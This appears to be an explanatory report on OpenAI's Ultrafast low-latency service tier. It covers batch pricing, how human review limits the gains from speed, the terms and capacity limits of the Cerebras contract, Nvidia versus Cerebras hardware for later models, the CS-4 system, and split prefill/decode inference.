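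**Batch processing.** OpenAI sells slower service at a discount for work that nobody is waiting for. Its Batch service costs half the Standard price. Some models also accept background requests at 30% off if the customer can wait up to two hours, or 40% off for up to eight. Summarizing 10,000 documents on GPT-6.2 Sol, with 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens each, would cost $30 on Batch, $60 on Standard and $180 on Ultrafast. Batch suits this job because the requests are independent. It would suit an agent poorly, because the agent could have to wait in the queue again at each of its 40 steps.

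### Human review

At 750 tokens per second, Sol writes about 560 words a second, while a person reads about 4. Even Standard, at around 40 words a second, writes about ten times as fast as that, so Ultrafast saves little time on text that a person has to read in full. It helps most with tokens that nobody reads, such as reasoning, tool calls and discarded drafts.

Most of the 60,000 tokens in the example would be of that kind. Suppose the agent's final result, a code change with a short explanation, is 3,000 tokens, or 2,250 words. Reading it once takes a little over 9 minutes, and checking the code properly takes longer. Including that reading time, the task takes 31 minutes on Standard and just under 14 on Ultrafast, so the speedup falls from 5.0 to 2.3. Even a chip that generated tokens instantly would raise it only to 2.5. Ultrafast may save no time if the result has to wait for a reviewer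 who is in a meeting.

Review also limits how many tasks a team can finish. In an eight-hour day, one reviewer could read about 51 of these results. An agent working continuously on Ultrafast would produce about 110, so more than half would go unread. Three agents on Standard would produce 66, still more than the reviewer could read, at a sixth of the price per task. For a steady stream of work, the team would gain more from making results easier to check than from a faster agent. For example, it could ask the agent for smaller changes or have automated tests reject obvious failures before review.

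Ultrafast makes skipping the review more tempting, because reading takes up most of the remaining time. In the example, skipping it would cut the task from 14 minutes to 4. But the team would lose its chance to catch mistakes before they do damage. If 5% of the changes had a serious fault, the Ultrafast agent would introduce five or six faulty changes a day, compared with about one for a single agent on Standard.

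Real error rates can be far higher. Sol scored highest of the three models on Rogo's finance test, at 53%, so nearly half of its final answers were wrong. The test may be harder than everyday work, but an analyst who forwarded such answers without reading them would be taking a large risk to save a few minutes. During an outage, a wrong fix can prolong the problem, and it leaves the engineers with changes to the system that none of them has read.

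In OpenAI's own incident work, Ultrafast shortens the time engineers spend gathering evidence and preparing a fix. OpenAI says the engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment. Having a person decide whether to use the fix gives up some of the speed, but is probably right for actions that are hard to undo.

Voice support and online shopping leave no time to review an answer first, because the customer hears or reads it immediately. A company using Ultrafast there has to set limits in advance. For example, it could let the model look up orders and approve small refunds, but have it pass larger ones to an employee. The company can also check a sample of conversations afterwards, which will catch repeated mistakes but won't help the first customers affected.

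## OpenAI's contract with Cerebras and the limits on capacity

Most companies that wanted to pay for Ultrafast in August couldn't buy it. OpenAI warned on its sign-up page that capacity was limited, and said it would expand access to GPT-5.6 Sol on the tier "as capacity grows". Cerebras provides that capacity by installing and running the wafers for OpenAI under a contract the two companies announced in January 2026. The number of customers OpenAI could admit therefore depended on how quickly Cerebras could install its machines in data centers.

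The contract's timetable and Cerebras's accounts both suggest that there was a shortage. It may not fully explain the restriction, because Katti said at the launch that OpenAI also wanted to learn from a small group first.

### The January agreement

On 14 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was adding 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing to its platform. Data-center operators often measure capacity by the electrical power available to run the equipment. Cerebras (2026) wrote that it would deploy the systems in stages, beginning in 2026. Deployment was to continue through 2028, and Cerebras would host the machines, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). The companies didn't disclose the price, but Bloomberg's sources put it at more than $10 billion.

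In April, Cerebras filed to list its shares. Its final prospectus, dated 13 May, values the deal at more than $20 billion, double the earlier figure from Bloomberg's sources. The prospectus still describes 750 megawatts and a deal announced in January, so the higher figure doesn't reflect a larger order. Bloomberg's sources may have counted only part of the payments, or the companies may have settled some terms later. At $20 billion, OpenAI is paying about $27 million per megawatt over the life of the contract.

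The April filing also disclosed a $1 billion loan from OpenAI to Cerebras, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Cerebras's accounts show that it received the money in the first half of 2026. At the end of June, Cerebras valued the outstanding loan at $918 million, with $736 million of that due within a year.

Claw Times, a small news site that drew partly on CNBC's reporting, gives more of the terms. Cerebras is to supply 250 megawatts a year from 2026 through 2028, and OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030. Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares on agreed terms) for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares. OpenAI earns all the warrants only if it buys 2 gigawatts, the original order plus the whole option.

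At Cerebras's IPO price, 33.4 million shares would have been worth about $6.2 billion, less whatever OpenAI has to pay for them. The warrants therefore work like a discount that grows as OpenAI buys more. Cerebras accounts for them similarly, gradually deducting the cost of customers' warrants from revenue.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its option for another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of September. That capacity would cost about $33 billion at the price of the first 750 megawatts, but Cerebras's backlog, the value of contracted work it has yet to deliver, grew only from $25.4 billion to about $26 billion between June and September.

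Under the same deal, the two companies agreed to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware together, according to Cerebras's prospectus. This could matter as much as adding machines, because a model whose layers each fit comfortably on one wafer, or whose KV cache uses less memory, could serve more customers with the same number of wafers.

### 750 megawatts and 750 tokens per second

The contract's 750 megawatts and Sol's 750 tokens per second are unrelated. The first figure is the power for all the machines OpenAI is due to receive by 2028, and the second is the speed at which Sol generates a single reply. More megawatts let OpenAI serve more people at once but don't make each reply faster.

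In the earlier example of a 70-wafer pipeline, one copy of the model would draw 1.75 megawatts, at about 25 kilowatts per wafer. If all 750 megawatts went to the wafers, they could run about 430 copies. With one request at each wafer, 30,000 replies would be in progress at once, each at 750 tokens per second. Half the power would support 15,000 replies at the same speed.

By the same calculation, the first year's 250 megawatts would support about 10,000 replies at a time. A software company with a thousand engineers, each running one agent, could use as much as a tenth of that. The real capacity could be several times higher if each wafer handles a batch of requests. It could also be much lower, because cooling and other equipment need power and OpenAI may use some of the wafers for other models.

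### From gpt-oss to Codex-Spark

Cerebras had run two kinds of OpenAI model before Sol. The first was gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Cerebras advertised a speed of about 3,000 tokens per second, nearly twice what He and colleagues projected with their own software. This may be because Cerebras's software is considerably faster or because Cerebras used speculative decoding.

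According to *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Systems To Power OpenAI* (Sen, 2026), OpenAI had worked with Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD to get the gpt-oss models running well on their hardware. The larger model has about 120 billion parameters and can fit on two Cerebras wafers at half a byte per weight.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on 12 February 2026, a month after the companies announced their contract, as a research preview for subscribers to the $200 ChatGPT plan. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* describes it as OpenAI's first production model on non-Nvidia hardware. The model generated more than 1,000 tokens per second, roughly 15 times as fast as its predecessor.

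But Codex-Spark was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI placed its performance between that model and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark, an ultra-fast coding model powered by Cerebras*. It accepted only text and had a context window of up to 128,000 tokens.

Codex-Spark also led OpenAI to speed up its servers and introduce WebSocket mode. OpenAI added a serving tier that prioritized low latency, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Together these changes cut the overhead of each round trip between the developer's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80%.

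Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens to call a tool, and each round trip has 0.5 seconds of overhead. At 65 tokens per second, writing takes 1.5 seconds, so overhead is a quarter of the total. At 1,000 tokens per second, writing takes 0.1 seconds and overhead is five-sixths of the total. Even an infinitely fast chip would only reduce the step from 0.6 seconds to 0.5, while cutting the overhead by 80% reduces it to 0.2.

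### What serving Sol added

OpenAI could reuse the connection and server changes for Sol. The new difficulty was the model's size, which meant Cerebras had to spread it over far more wafers.

| Model on Cerebras chips | Date | Total parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | August 2025 | About 120 billion | About 3,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | Not published | Over 1,000 |
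| Kimi K2.6 | May 2026 | 1 trillion | 981 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Not published; an outside estimate is 3 trillion | Up to 750 |

Kimi K2.6, which runs on about 20 wafers, is the most useful comparison. Sol's maximum speed is about a quarter lower than Kimi's. If Sol has three trillion parameters, that is a modest loss of speed for a model three times the size, as expected from the pipeline design.

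Size has a much larger effect on how Cerebras can add capacity. Kimi's 20 wafers draw about half a megawatt. A copy of Sol would need 1.75 megawatts with the 70 wafers in the example, or 3 megawatts with the 120 wafers estimated to give it as much spare memory as Kimi has. Cerebras therefore can't add capacity for Sol a few machines at a time. Every wafer in the pipeline has to work for the model to produce any tokens, so Cerebras presumably needs spare wafers or spare copies to keep the service running when a wafer fails.

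### The shortage of data-center space

Cerebras (2026) published its second-quarter results on 12 August, the day before the Ultrafast preview. It reported more than 600 megawatts of data-center capacity "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027". OpenAI's share would be 500 megawatts by then if Cerebras keeps to 250 a year, leaving little more than 100 for Cerebras's other cloud customers, although Amazon Web Services (AWS) plans to put Cerebras machines in its own data centers.

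The 600 megawatts include sites that Cerebras had contracted for but that weren't yet running, so they don't show how much capacity OpenAI could use in August. Revenue allows a rough estimate. Cerebras's cloud business took in $126 million in the second quarter, or about $500 million a year. If OpenAI's $20 billion covers four years of use, which is an assumption, the full 750 megawatts would bring in $5 billion a year. On that basis, Cerebras was running about 75 megawatts for all its cloud customers in the spring and had yet to deliver most of OpenAI's first 250.

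Cerebras seemed less worried about making the chips. It expected to increase its manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026 and had secured wafers from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It also pointed out that its processors don't need HBM, TSMC's most advanced chip packaging or its 3-nanometer production process. All three were in short supply, which may help Cerebras compete with companies that need them.

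Buildings with enough power were harder to get. Cerebras's shares fell 10% in June after its first results as a listed company, when a shortage of data-center space reduced its margins (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, three times as much as a year earlier. It also arranged to borrow up to $850 million more to acquire data centers faster.

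Cerebras's August results show the effect of this expansion on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product or service. The margin was 14% under standard accounting rules and 41% on the company's own "core" measure. Most of the gap comes from $44 million for customers' warrants and $15 million for employees' shares, neither of which requires Cerebras to pay cash.

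The core margin is a better guide to the cost of running the machines, and it also fell. Cerebras's half-year and second-quarter figures together imply that the core margin on cloud services dropped from 53% in the first quarter to 42% in the second, while core cloud revenue rose by 60%. Cerebras expected its overall core margin to fall to between 38% and 40% in the third quarter. A company that has to lease and equip buildings before customers can use them would expect margins like these, and they should recover as the buildings fill. If they don't, OpenAI's capacity may be expensive to provide even in full buildings.

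Cerebras's shares fell nearly 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*, even though the company had beaten its own forecasts for core results and raised its outlook for the year.

Cerebras may also be able to serve more customers without needing more buildings. It has developed a system with AMD that moves prefill to other chips and leaves only decode to the wafers. Cerebras says the system can increase total output by up to five times, and planned to put it into production in the fourth quarter. It did not say whether OpenAI would use it. A fivefold gain would increase access to Ultrafast more than the entire second year of the contract would, but the actual gain could be much smaller and probably depends on prompt length.

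### How far Cerebras depends on OpenAI

Before the OpenAI contract, Cerebras depended on two organizations in the United Arab Emirates, the technology company G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. They provided about 86% of its $510 million revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. The OpenAI contract is worth about 40 times that amount.

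When Cerebras listed in May, the contract gave investors a reason to expect much faster growth. Cerebras offered 30 million shares at $185 each and raised $6.4 billion after the banks exercised their option to buy more. That was more than twelve times its 2025 revenue, and the company needed much of the money to build capacity it had already sold.

OpenAI accounts for most of what Cerebras expects to earn. If nearly all of OpenAI's $20 billion contract was still undelivered in June, as the small cloud revenue suggests, it made up almost 80% of Cerebras's $25.4 billion backlog. OpenAI's share of current revenue is less clear. Cerebras hosts OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI's payments should count as cloud revenue, which was about 70% of Cerebras's total revenue in the second quarter. OpenAI's share was lower than that because other cloud customers were paying too.

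| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $83 million | $126 million | $142 million |
| Hardware revenue | $111 million | $54 million | $69 million |
| Total revenue | $193 million | $180 million | $211 million |
| Core revenue | $191 million | $210 million | $231 million |

Cerebras published its latest results, for the third quarter, on 12 November. Cloud revenue was 3.7 times its level a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), but only 13% higher than in the second quarter. Cerebras raised its forecast for 2026 core revenue to between $940 million and $960 million. To reach that range, it needs at least $308 million in the fourth quarter, a third more than in the third quarter. An increase that big would be consistent with a large block of new capacity coming into use before the end of the year.

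Most of the OpenAI money is a long way off. In August, Cerebras planned to more than triple its revenue in 2027, to at least about $2.7 billion. If it only just met that target and all its revenue in 2026 and 2027 came from OpenAI, about $16 billion of the contract would remain. Cerebras is due to install the last machines in 2028, but OpenAI will probably be paying for them well after that.

Cerebras has signed deals with AWS and Oracle, and in November it announced one with Microsoft that should start to bring in revenue in early 2027. But Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, noted that the small rise in the backlog did little to settle concerns about the size of these deals. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told analysts that OpenAI still accounted for a significant part of the backlog.

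Cerebras warns investors that it could suffer if OpenAI reduces its demand or if Cerebras fails to meet its own obligations under the contract. The shortage of buildings makes the second risk a real one. Investors worried about the first risk in the autumn, when Cerebras shares fell 20% in a week after OpenAI chose Nvidia chips for Ultrafast on GPT-6.1 Sol. On 5 December, Prior (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* that one customer relationship was moving the shares more than any technology partnership announced that month.

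## Which chips run Ultrafast for later models

OpenAI first ran Ultrafast on Cerebras chips, then used Nvidia chips for the next model. Ultrafast is a service tier, so OpenAI can choose the hardware for each model. Customers send the same `service_tier` setting either way, and OpenAI's instructions don't describe a way to pick a chip.

| Model on Ultrafast | First offered (2026) | Chips | Who says so |
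|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 August | Cerebras | OpenAI and Cerebras |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29 September | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia, quoting OpenAI staff |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 October | Probably Nvidia GPUs | CNBC |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | Not disclosed | No one |

### How OpenAI sped up GPT-6 Astra on GPUs

The evidence for Astra comes from Nvidia. In *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) wrote on 1 October that Astra's Ultrafast tier runs on Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200, and generates tokens up to eight times as fast as Standard. Reports put Ultrafast's top speed at 300 tokens per second, which would make Standard's speed about 38 tokens per second.

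OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs Astra. Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on running its models, told Nvidia that Astra can write fast kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Uday Ruddarraju, OpenAI's chief technology officer of compute, said the company had used internal models to optimize inference on Nvidia's chips.

Better kernels can make a large difference at these speeds. For example, a kernel that combines several operations removes some of the short pauses between them. TileRT's developers also worked to eliminate these pauses.

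OpenAI hasn't said how much of the eightfold gain came from software. Some of it presumably came from giving each customer a larger share of the hardware. When He and colleagues set up their H200s for speed instead of large batches, each user's speed rose by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6. If Astra gained a similar amount this way, the remaining factor of three or four would have to come from better kernels and from spreading each reply over more GPUs.

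The reported 300 tokens per second is well within what the hardware should allow. At that speed, the model in the earlier example, with 70 layers and 150 GB of active weights, has 3.3 milliseconds to generate each token. Its 140 all-reduces would take about 0.7 milliseconds. Reading the weights in the remaining 2.6 milliseconds requires the bandwidth of about seven B200s, and it takes 16 just to store the model. Astra may be larger than the example, and all-reduces among 16 GPUs probably take longer than the eight-GPU measurement used here, but the spare bandwidth leaves room for both.

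If the reported speed is right, the limit of 200 tokens per second that Xie, Shan and Chu set for GPUs of this generation was too low.

### The evidence on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2

The main source on GPT-6.1 Sol is a CNBC report that OpenAI chose Nvidia's GPUs over Cerebras's chips for Ultrafast. 杨 repeats that report in a Chinese financial news article, *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, and attributes a fall in Cerebras's shares to the choice. Nvidia names only GPT-6 Astra in its own post.

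CNBC may have meant Astra. On 29 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and opened Ultrafast on Astra to API customers, who could not use Ultrafast on GPT-6.1 Sol until 8 October. Because the two announcements came on the same day, a reporter could easily have named the wrong model when reporting the use of Nvidia chips.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra more likely both use Nvidia chips. 智东西 reported a maximum speedup of eight times for GPT-6.1 Sol, the same as Nvidia gave for Astra, and OpenAI charges six times the Standard price for both. That would be a coincidence if one model ran on wafers and the other on GPUs, although OpenAI could sell two different systems on the same terms.

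OpenAI offers Ultrafast with processing in the European Union for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for Astra. The same restriction applies to Fast, so the difference probably depends on where OpenAI runs each model rather than on anything specific to Ultrafast.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have named the chips behind Ultrafast for GPT-6.2. The mode's lower introductory price could reflect cheaper hardware, better software or a wish to win customers, so it isn't enough to identify the chips.

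### What the choice meant for Cerebras

Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week, to their lowest level since the company listed in May. Investors had reason to expect better news, because on 25 September 华尔街见闻, the site that published 杨's article, had published a report that OpenAI's planned $500 subscription might use Cerebras capacity. But when OpenAI launched Ultrafast for that plan's subscribers, Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra.

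杨 reports that investors feared OpenAI was gradually moving its most important work to Nvidia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that Friday that Cerebras was a close partner and that the two companies were still working together on speed. He didn't promise to run any particular model on Cerebras chips. Cerebras shares rose more than 10% at one point the following Monday.

Citi's analysts thought investors were reading too much into one launch. They expected leading AI companies to run their newest models on in-house chips first and move them later to outside providers or Cerebras's cloud. "In-house" presumably means hardware a company already uses for its other services, since Nvidia makes the chips. The analysts left their forecasts for Cerebras's revenue through 2028 unchanged.

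GPT-5.6 Sol partly fits Citi's account. Customers could use it on Standard in July and on Cerebras chips in August. But OpenAI had announced the Cerebras version in June, when it introduced the model, so OpenAI was hardly moving an older model to Cerebras after finishing with it.

The pace of new releases is a bigger problem for Citi's argument. GPT-6.2 Sol replaced GPT-6.1 Sol after seven weeks. If a model reaches Cerebras five weeks after its general release, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, it may be OpenAI's newest model for only two more weeks. By early December, OpenAI had not announced a Cerebras version of Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and both already had successors.

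An older model on faster chips also has to compete with a newer one that needs less time for the same work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026) reports that the accounting software company Basis found that GPT-6.2 Astra cut its average time for long accounting tasks by 50%, and for its most complex work by up to 73%.

The share-price fall therefore reflected a real risk, but OpenAI's choice of chips for two models is weak evidence about the size of its Cerebras contract. OpenAI could use its Cerebras capacity for other models or future versions of Ultrafast.

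### Wafers and GPUs compared

**Output speed.** Cerebras has the higher published maximum, at 750 tokens per second compared with a reported 300. A 3,000-token answer would take 4 seconds at the faster speed and 10 at the slower. The gap is proportionally smaller for tasks that also spend time on tools. The coding agent described earlier, which writes 60,000 tokens and spends 3 minutes on tools, would finish in 4.3 minutes at 750 tokens per second and 6.3 at 300. The two speeds are for different models, so part of the difference may come from Astra's size.

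OpenAI never published a price for GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast, so customers can't compare what the two kinds of chip would cost them. Power use gives a rough idea of the running costs. The 70 wafers in the earlier example produce 52,500 tokens per second from 1.75 megawatts, or 30 tokens per second per kilowatt. Lenovo's version of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, is rated at 135 kilowatts, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). To match the wafers' output per kilowatt, the rack would have to produce about 4,000 tokens per second, enough for 13 to 14 replies at once at 300 tokens per second each.

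Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many fast replies such a rack can handle on Astra. The wafers could also handle more requests than in the example by batching them, though each reply would be slower. But a single GPU rack has 20 terabytes of memory, enough to hold six copies of the example's three-terabyte model. OpenAI could therefore start selling a fast tier with one rack, whereas it would need at least 70 wafers to do so on Cerebras.

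Harris argues that customers can use the same Nvidia hardware for training and for running models, and move it between the two as demand changes. Nvidia benefits from this argument, but the flexibility matters to OpenAI, which doesn't know how many people will pay for Ultrafast. If demand is weak, OpenAI can use the GPUs for Standard instead. It can also use Cerebras's wafers for other models, but running cheap, slow requests on them would be wasteful.

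The gap between a model's release and its arrival on Ultrafast has shrunk from five weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol to just under four for Astra, nine days for GPT-6.1 Sol and none for GPT-6.2. Cerebras already had GPT-5.6 Sol running on its wafers in July, so much of the five-week delay may have come from limited capacity or OpenAI's own testing. The shrinking gap therefore may not mean that new models take less time to adapt to GPUs than to Cerebras chips.

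GPUs probably have some advantage here. OpenAI already has working GPU software for each model when it launches Standard, while Cerebras has to fit the layers into 44 GB per wafer and write kernels for an unusual chip. Tillet credited Nvidia's tools and documentation with making OpenAI's models good at programming Nvidia GPUs. Fewer people write software for wafers, so models presumably have less material to learn from. The same models could still help Cerebras's engineers, which would narrow the gap.

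### Cerebras's next system, the CS-4

Cerebras announced the CS-4 system on 18 August, five days after the Ultrafast preview. Cerebras (2026) describes it as three WSE-3 Turbo processors in a redesigned rack, up to twice as fast as the CS-3.

The CS-4's processor is probably the existing WSE-3 design running at a higher clock speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that it has the same transistor count, core count, memory and manufacturing process as the WSE-3. The Register concluded that Cerebras had raised the clock from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz.

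| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per system | 1 | 3 |
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per wafer | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2 microseconds |
| Power per wafer | about 25 kW | about 40–47 kW (The Register's estimate) |

A model like Sol could plausibly run twice as fast. In the 70-layer example, each token takes 0.35 milliseconds to travel between wafers and spends 0.98 milliseconds on them. With the shorter delays and a doubled clock, these times would fall to 0.14 and 0.49 milliseconds, allowing about 1,600 tokens per second. The model would still need 70 wafers, because each wafer would hold no more than before.

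Cerebras's claims for much larger models are harder to accept. In August it wrote that the CS-4 could exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters, a speed it extrapolated from its own tests. On its product page, Cerebras makes the same claim for models with more than 50 trillion parameters.

At half a byte per weight, 50 trillion parameters need about 570 wafers. If each token has to pass through them in sequence, the trips between wafers alone take 1.14 milliseconds, which limits the system to about 880 tokens per second even if the wafers compute instantly. Speculative decoding could exceed this limit by producing several tokens per pass. The 10-trillion-parameter claim is more realistic, since the trips would take about 0.23 milliseconds.

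The claim of "up to 30 times" the speed of GPUs is based on one small model, gpt-oss-120B, and The Next Web points out that Cerebras didn't name the GPU systems it used for comparison. That figure is of little use to a buyer considering Ultrafast, for which the best comparison so far is 750 versus 300 tokens per second.

Cerebras also expects up to ten times as much output per watt as on the CS-3. If The Register's power estimate is right, doubling the clock speed would raise output per watt by a quarter at most. Most of the improvement would have to come from elsewhere, probably from moving prompt processing to other chips, which Cerebras credits with a fivefold gain.

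Cerebras said in August that the first CS-4s would ship by the end of September. It disclosed no prices or customer agreements. It named OpenAI among other companies at the launch, but neither company has said that Ultrafast will use the CS-4. Cerebras plans a CS-5 for 2027.

### Nvidia for prompts, Cerebras for answers

On 1 December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced that they would combine their systems. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks handle prefill, Cerebras's CS-3s handle decode, and Nvidia's Dynamo software manages requests across the two. This split is called disaggregated inference. Cerebras had already made similar arrangements with AWS in March and AMD in July, and in August The Next Web still described it as willing to work with everyone in AI hardware except Nvidia.

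Each chip runs the stage it is better at. Prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, and a B200 does about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt as a WSE-3. Decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the WSE-3 has about 100 times as much bandwidth per kilowatt as the B200.

Separating the stages also stops them from interfering with each other. Cerebras compares a shared system to a kitchen where one chef both prepares ingredients and cooks, so plates in progress wait whenever a large order arrives. When the stages run separately, a long new prompt no longer holds up replies that other customers are already receiving. A 2024 study, DistServe, showed the benefits of this approach before either company adopted it, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026).

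#### Where the fivefold gain comes from

The best evidence comes from Cerebras's work with AMD. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, reports a 14 November test on a public service running gpt-oss-120B. When Cerebras moved prefill from its CS-3s to AMD GPUs, output per megawatt rose fivefold and replies came just as fast.

A gain that large suggests that the wafers had been processing prompts (prefill) most of the time. By Amdahl's law, moving prefill elsewhere raises a wafer's output fivefold if prefill took up 80% of its time. The share would have to be higher if Cerebras counted the power used by the GPUs. If prefill took up only 20%, output would rise by a quarter. The benefit for another service depends on how much of its work is processing prompts rather than generating answers.

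Coding agents send long prompts, but prompt caching already removes much of the prefill work, so OpenAI could gain much less than fivefold from such a system on Ultrafast.

The companies have published no comparable test with Nvidia's GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that they also gave no speed, power figure or customer name for the joint system. The companies promise more output per megawatt, so the joint system's main benefit would be serving more people at existing speeds. Replies to long prompts could start sooner, but the wafers determine the speed after that.

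#### Moving the KV cache

The GPUs build a KV cache while processing the prompt, and the wafers must receive it before they can begin an answer. Cerebras's KVPortal software sends the cache over Ethernet using remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory.

If the cache were the size that Davies and colleagues calculated for Llama 3 405B, a 96,000-token prompt would produce about 24 GB. Sending that much through one wafer's external connection would take 0.16 seconds, during which Ultrafast could write about 120 tokens. In a pipeline, each wafer needs only the part of the cache for its own layers, so the transfers can run in parallel and finish much sooner if the network can carry them all at once.

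A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters for one long answer, but it could add four seconds for an agent that makes 40 short calls. Dynamo reduces the problem by assigning requests based partly on where caches already are, and by moving caches between faster and slower memory. GeekRadar warns that a congested network link or a busy group of decode machines could still use up part of the time saved.

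The split also makes the service harder to run. QCon SF, a software conference, writes in its description of a talk by Cerebras engineers that getting the higher output turns inference into "a fundamentally distributed systems problem". Each reply now depends on two kinds of machine and the network between them, and the operator has to guess how much of each it will need. If prompts suddenly get longer, the wafers may sit idle while the GPUs catch up. Nvidia's GPUs can at least switch to other work when there are few prompts.

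#### When the joint system is due

Cerebras expects to offer the joint system through its cloud by the end of 2026, and the companies say installation in customers' own data centers has begun. In 2027, they plan to add Nvidia's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, and Cerebras's CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection for other companies' hardware.

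Nvidia has another way to speed up decode. It licensed technology for $20 billion from Groq, whose chips also rely on SRAM, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*. ABI Research describes a rack of 256 Groq chips that works with Nvidia's GPUs. During decode, the GPUs handle attention, the part of each layer that uses the KV cache, while the Groq chips handle the experts. The two kinds of chip have to exchange results at every layer for every token, whereas the Cerebras design sends the cache once, before the answer begins. The Groq design can keep a large cache in the GPUs' HBM, but it needs a very fast connection between the chips.

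Cerebras shares rose about 26% in a day on news of the partnership, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reports that they had closed about 46% below their May offering price the day before. Even after the rise, they were almost a third below that price. The companies didn't disclose financial terms.

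Neither company has said that OpenAI will use the joint system. Talpade names AWS and three smaller companies as early users of Cerebras's split design in their own data centers. OpenAI isn't among them, but Cerebras hosts OpenAI's machines and could add GPUs for prefill there. An Ultrafast request might then use Nvidia chips to process the prompt and Cerebras chips to generate the answer, without customers having to change the setting in their code.
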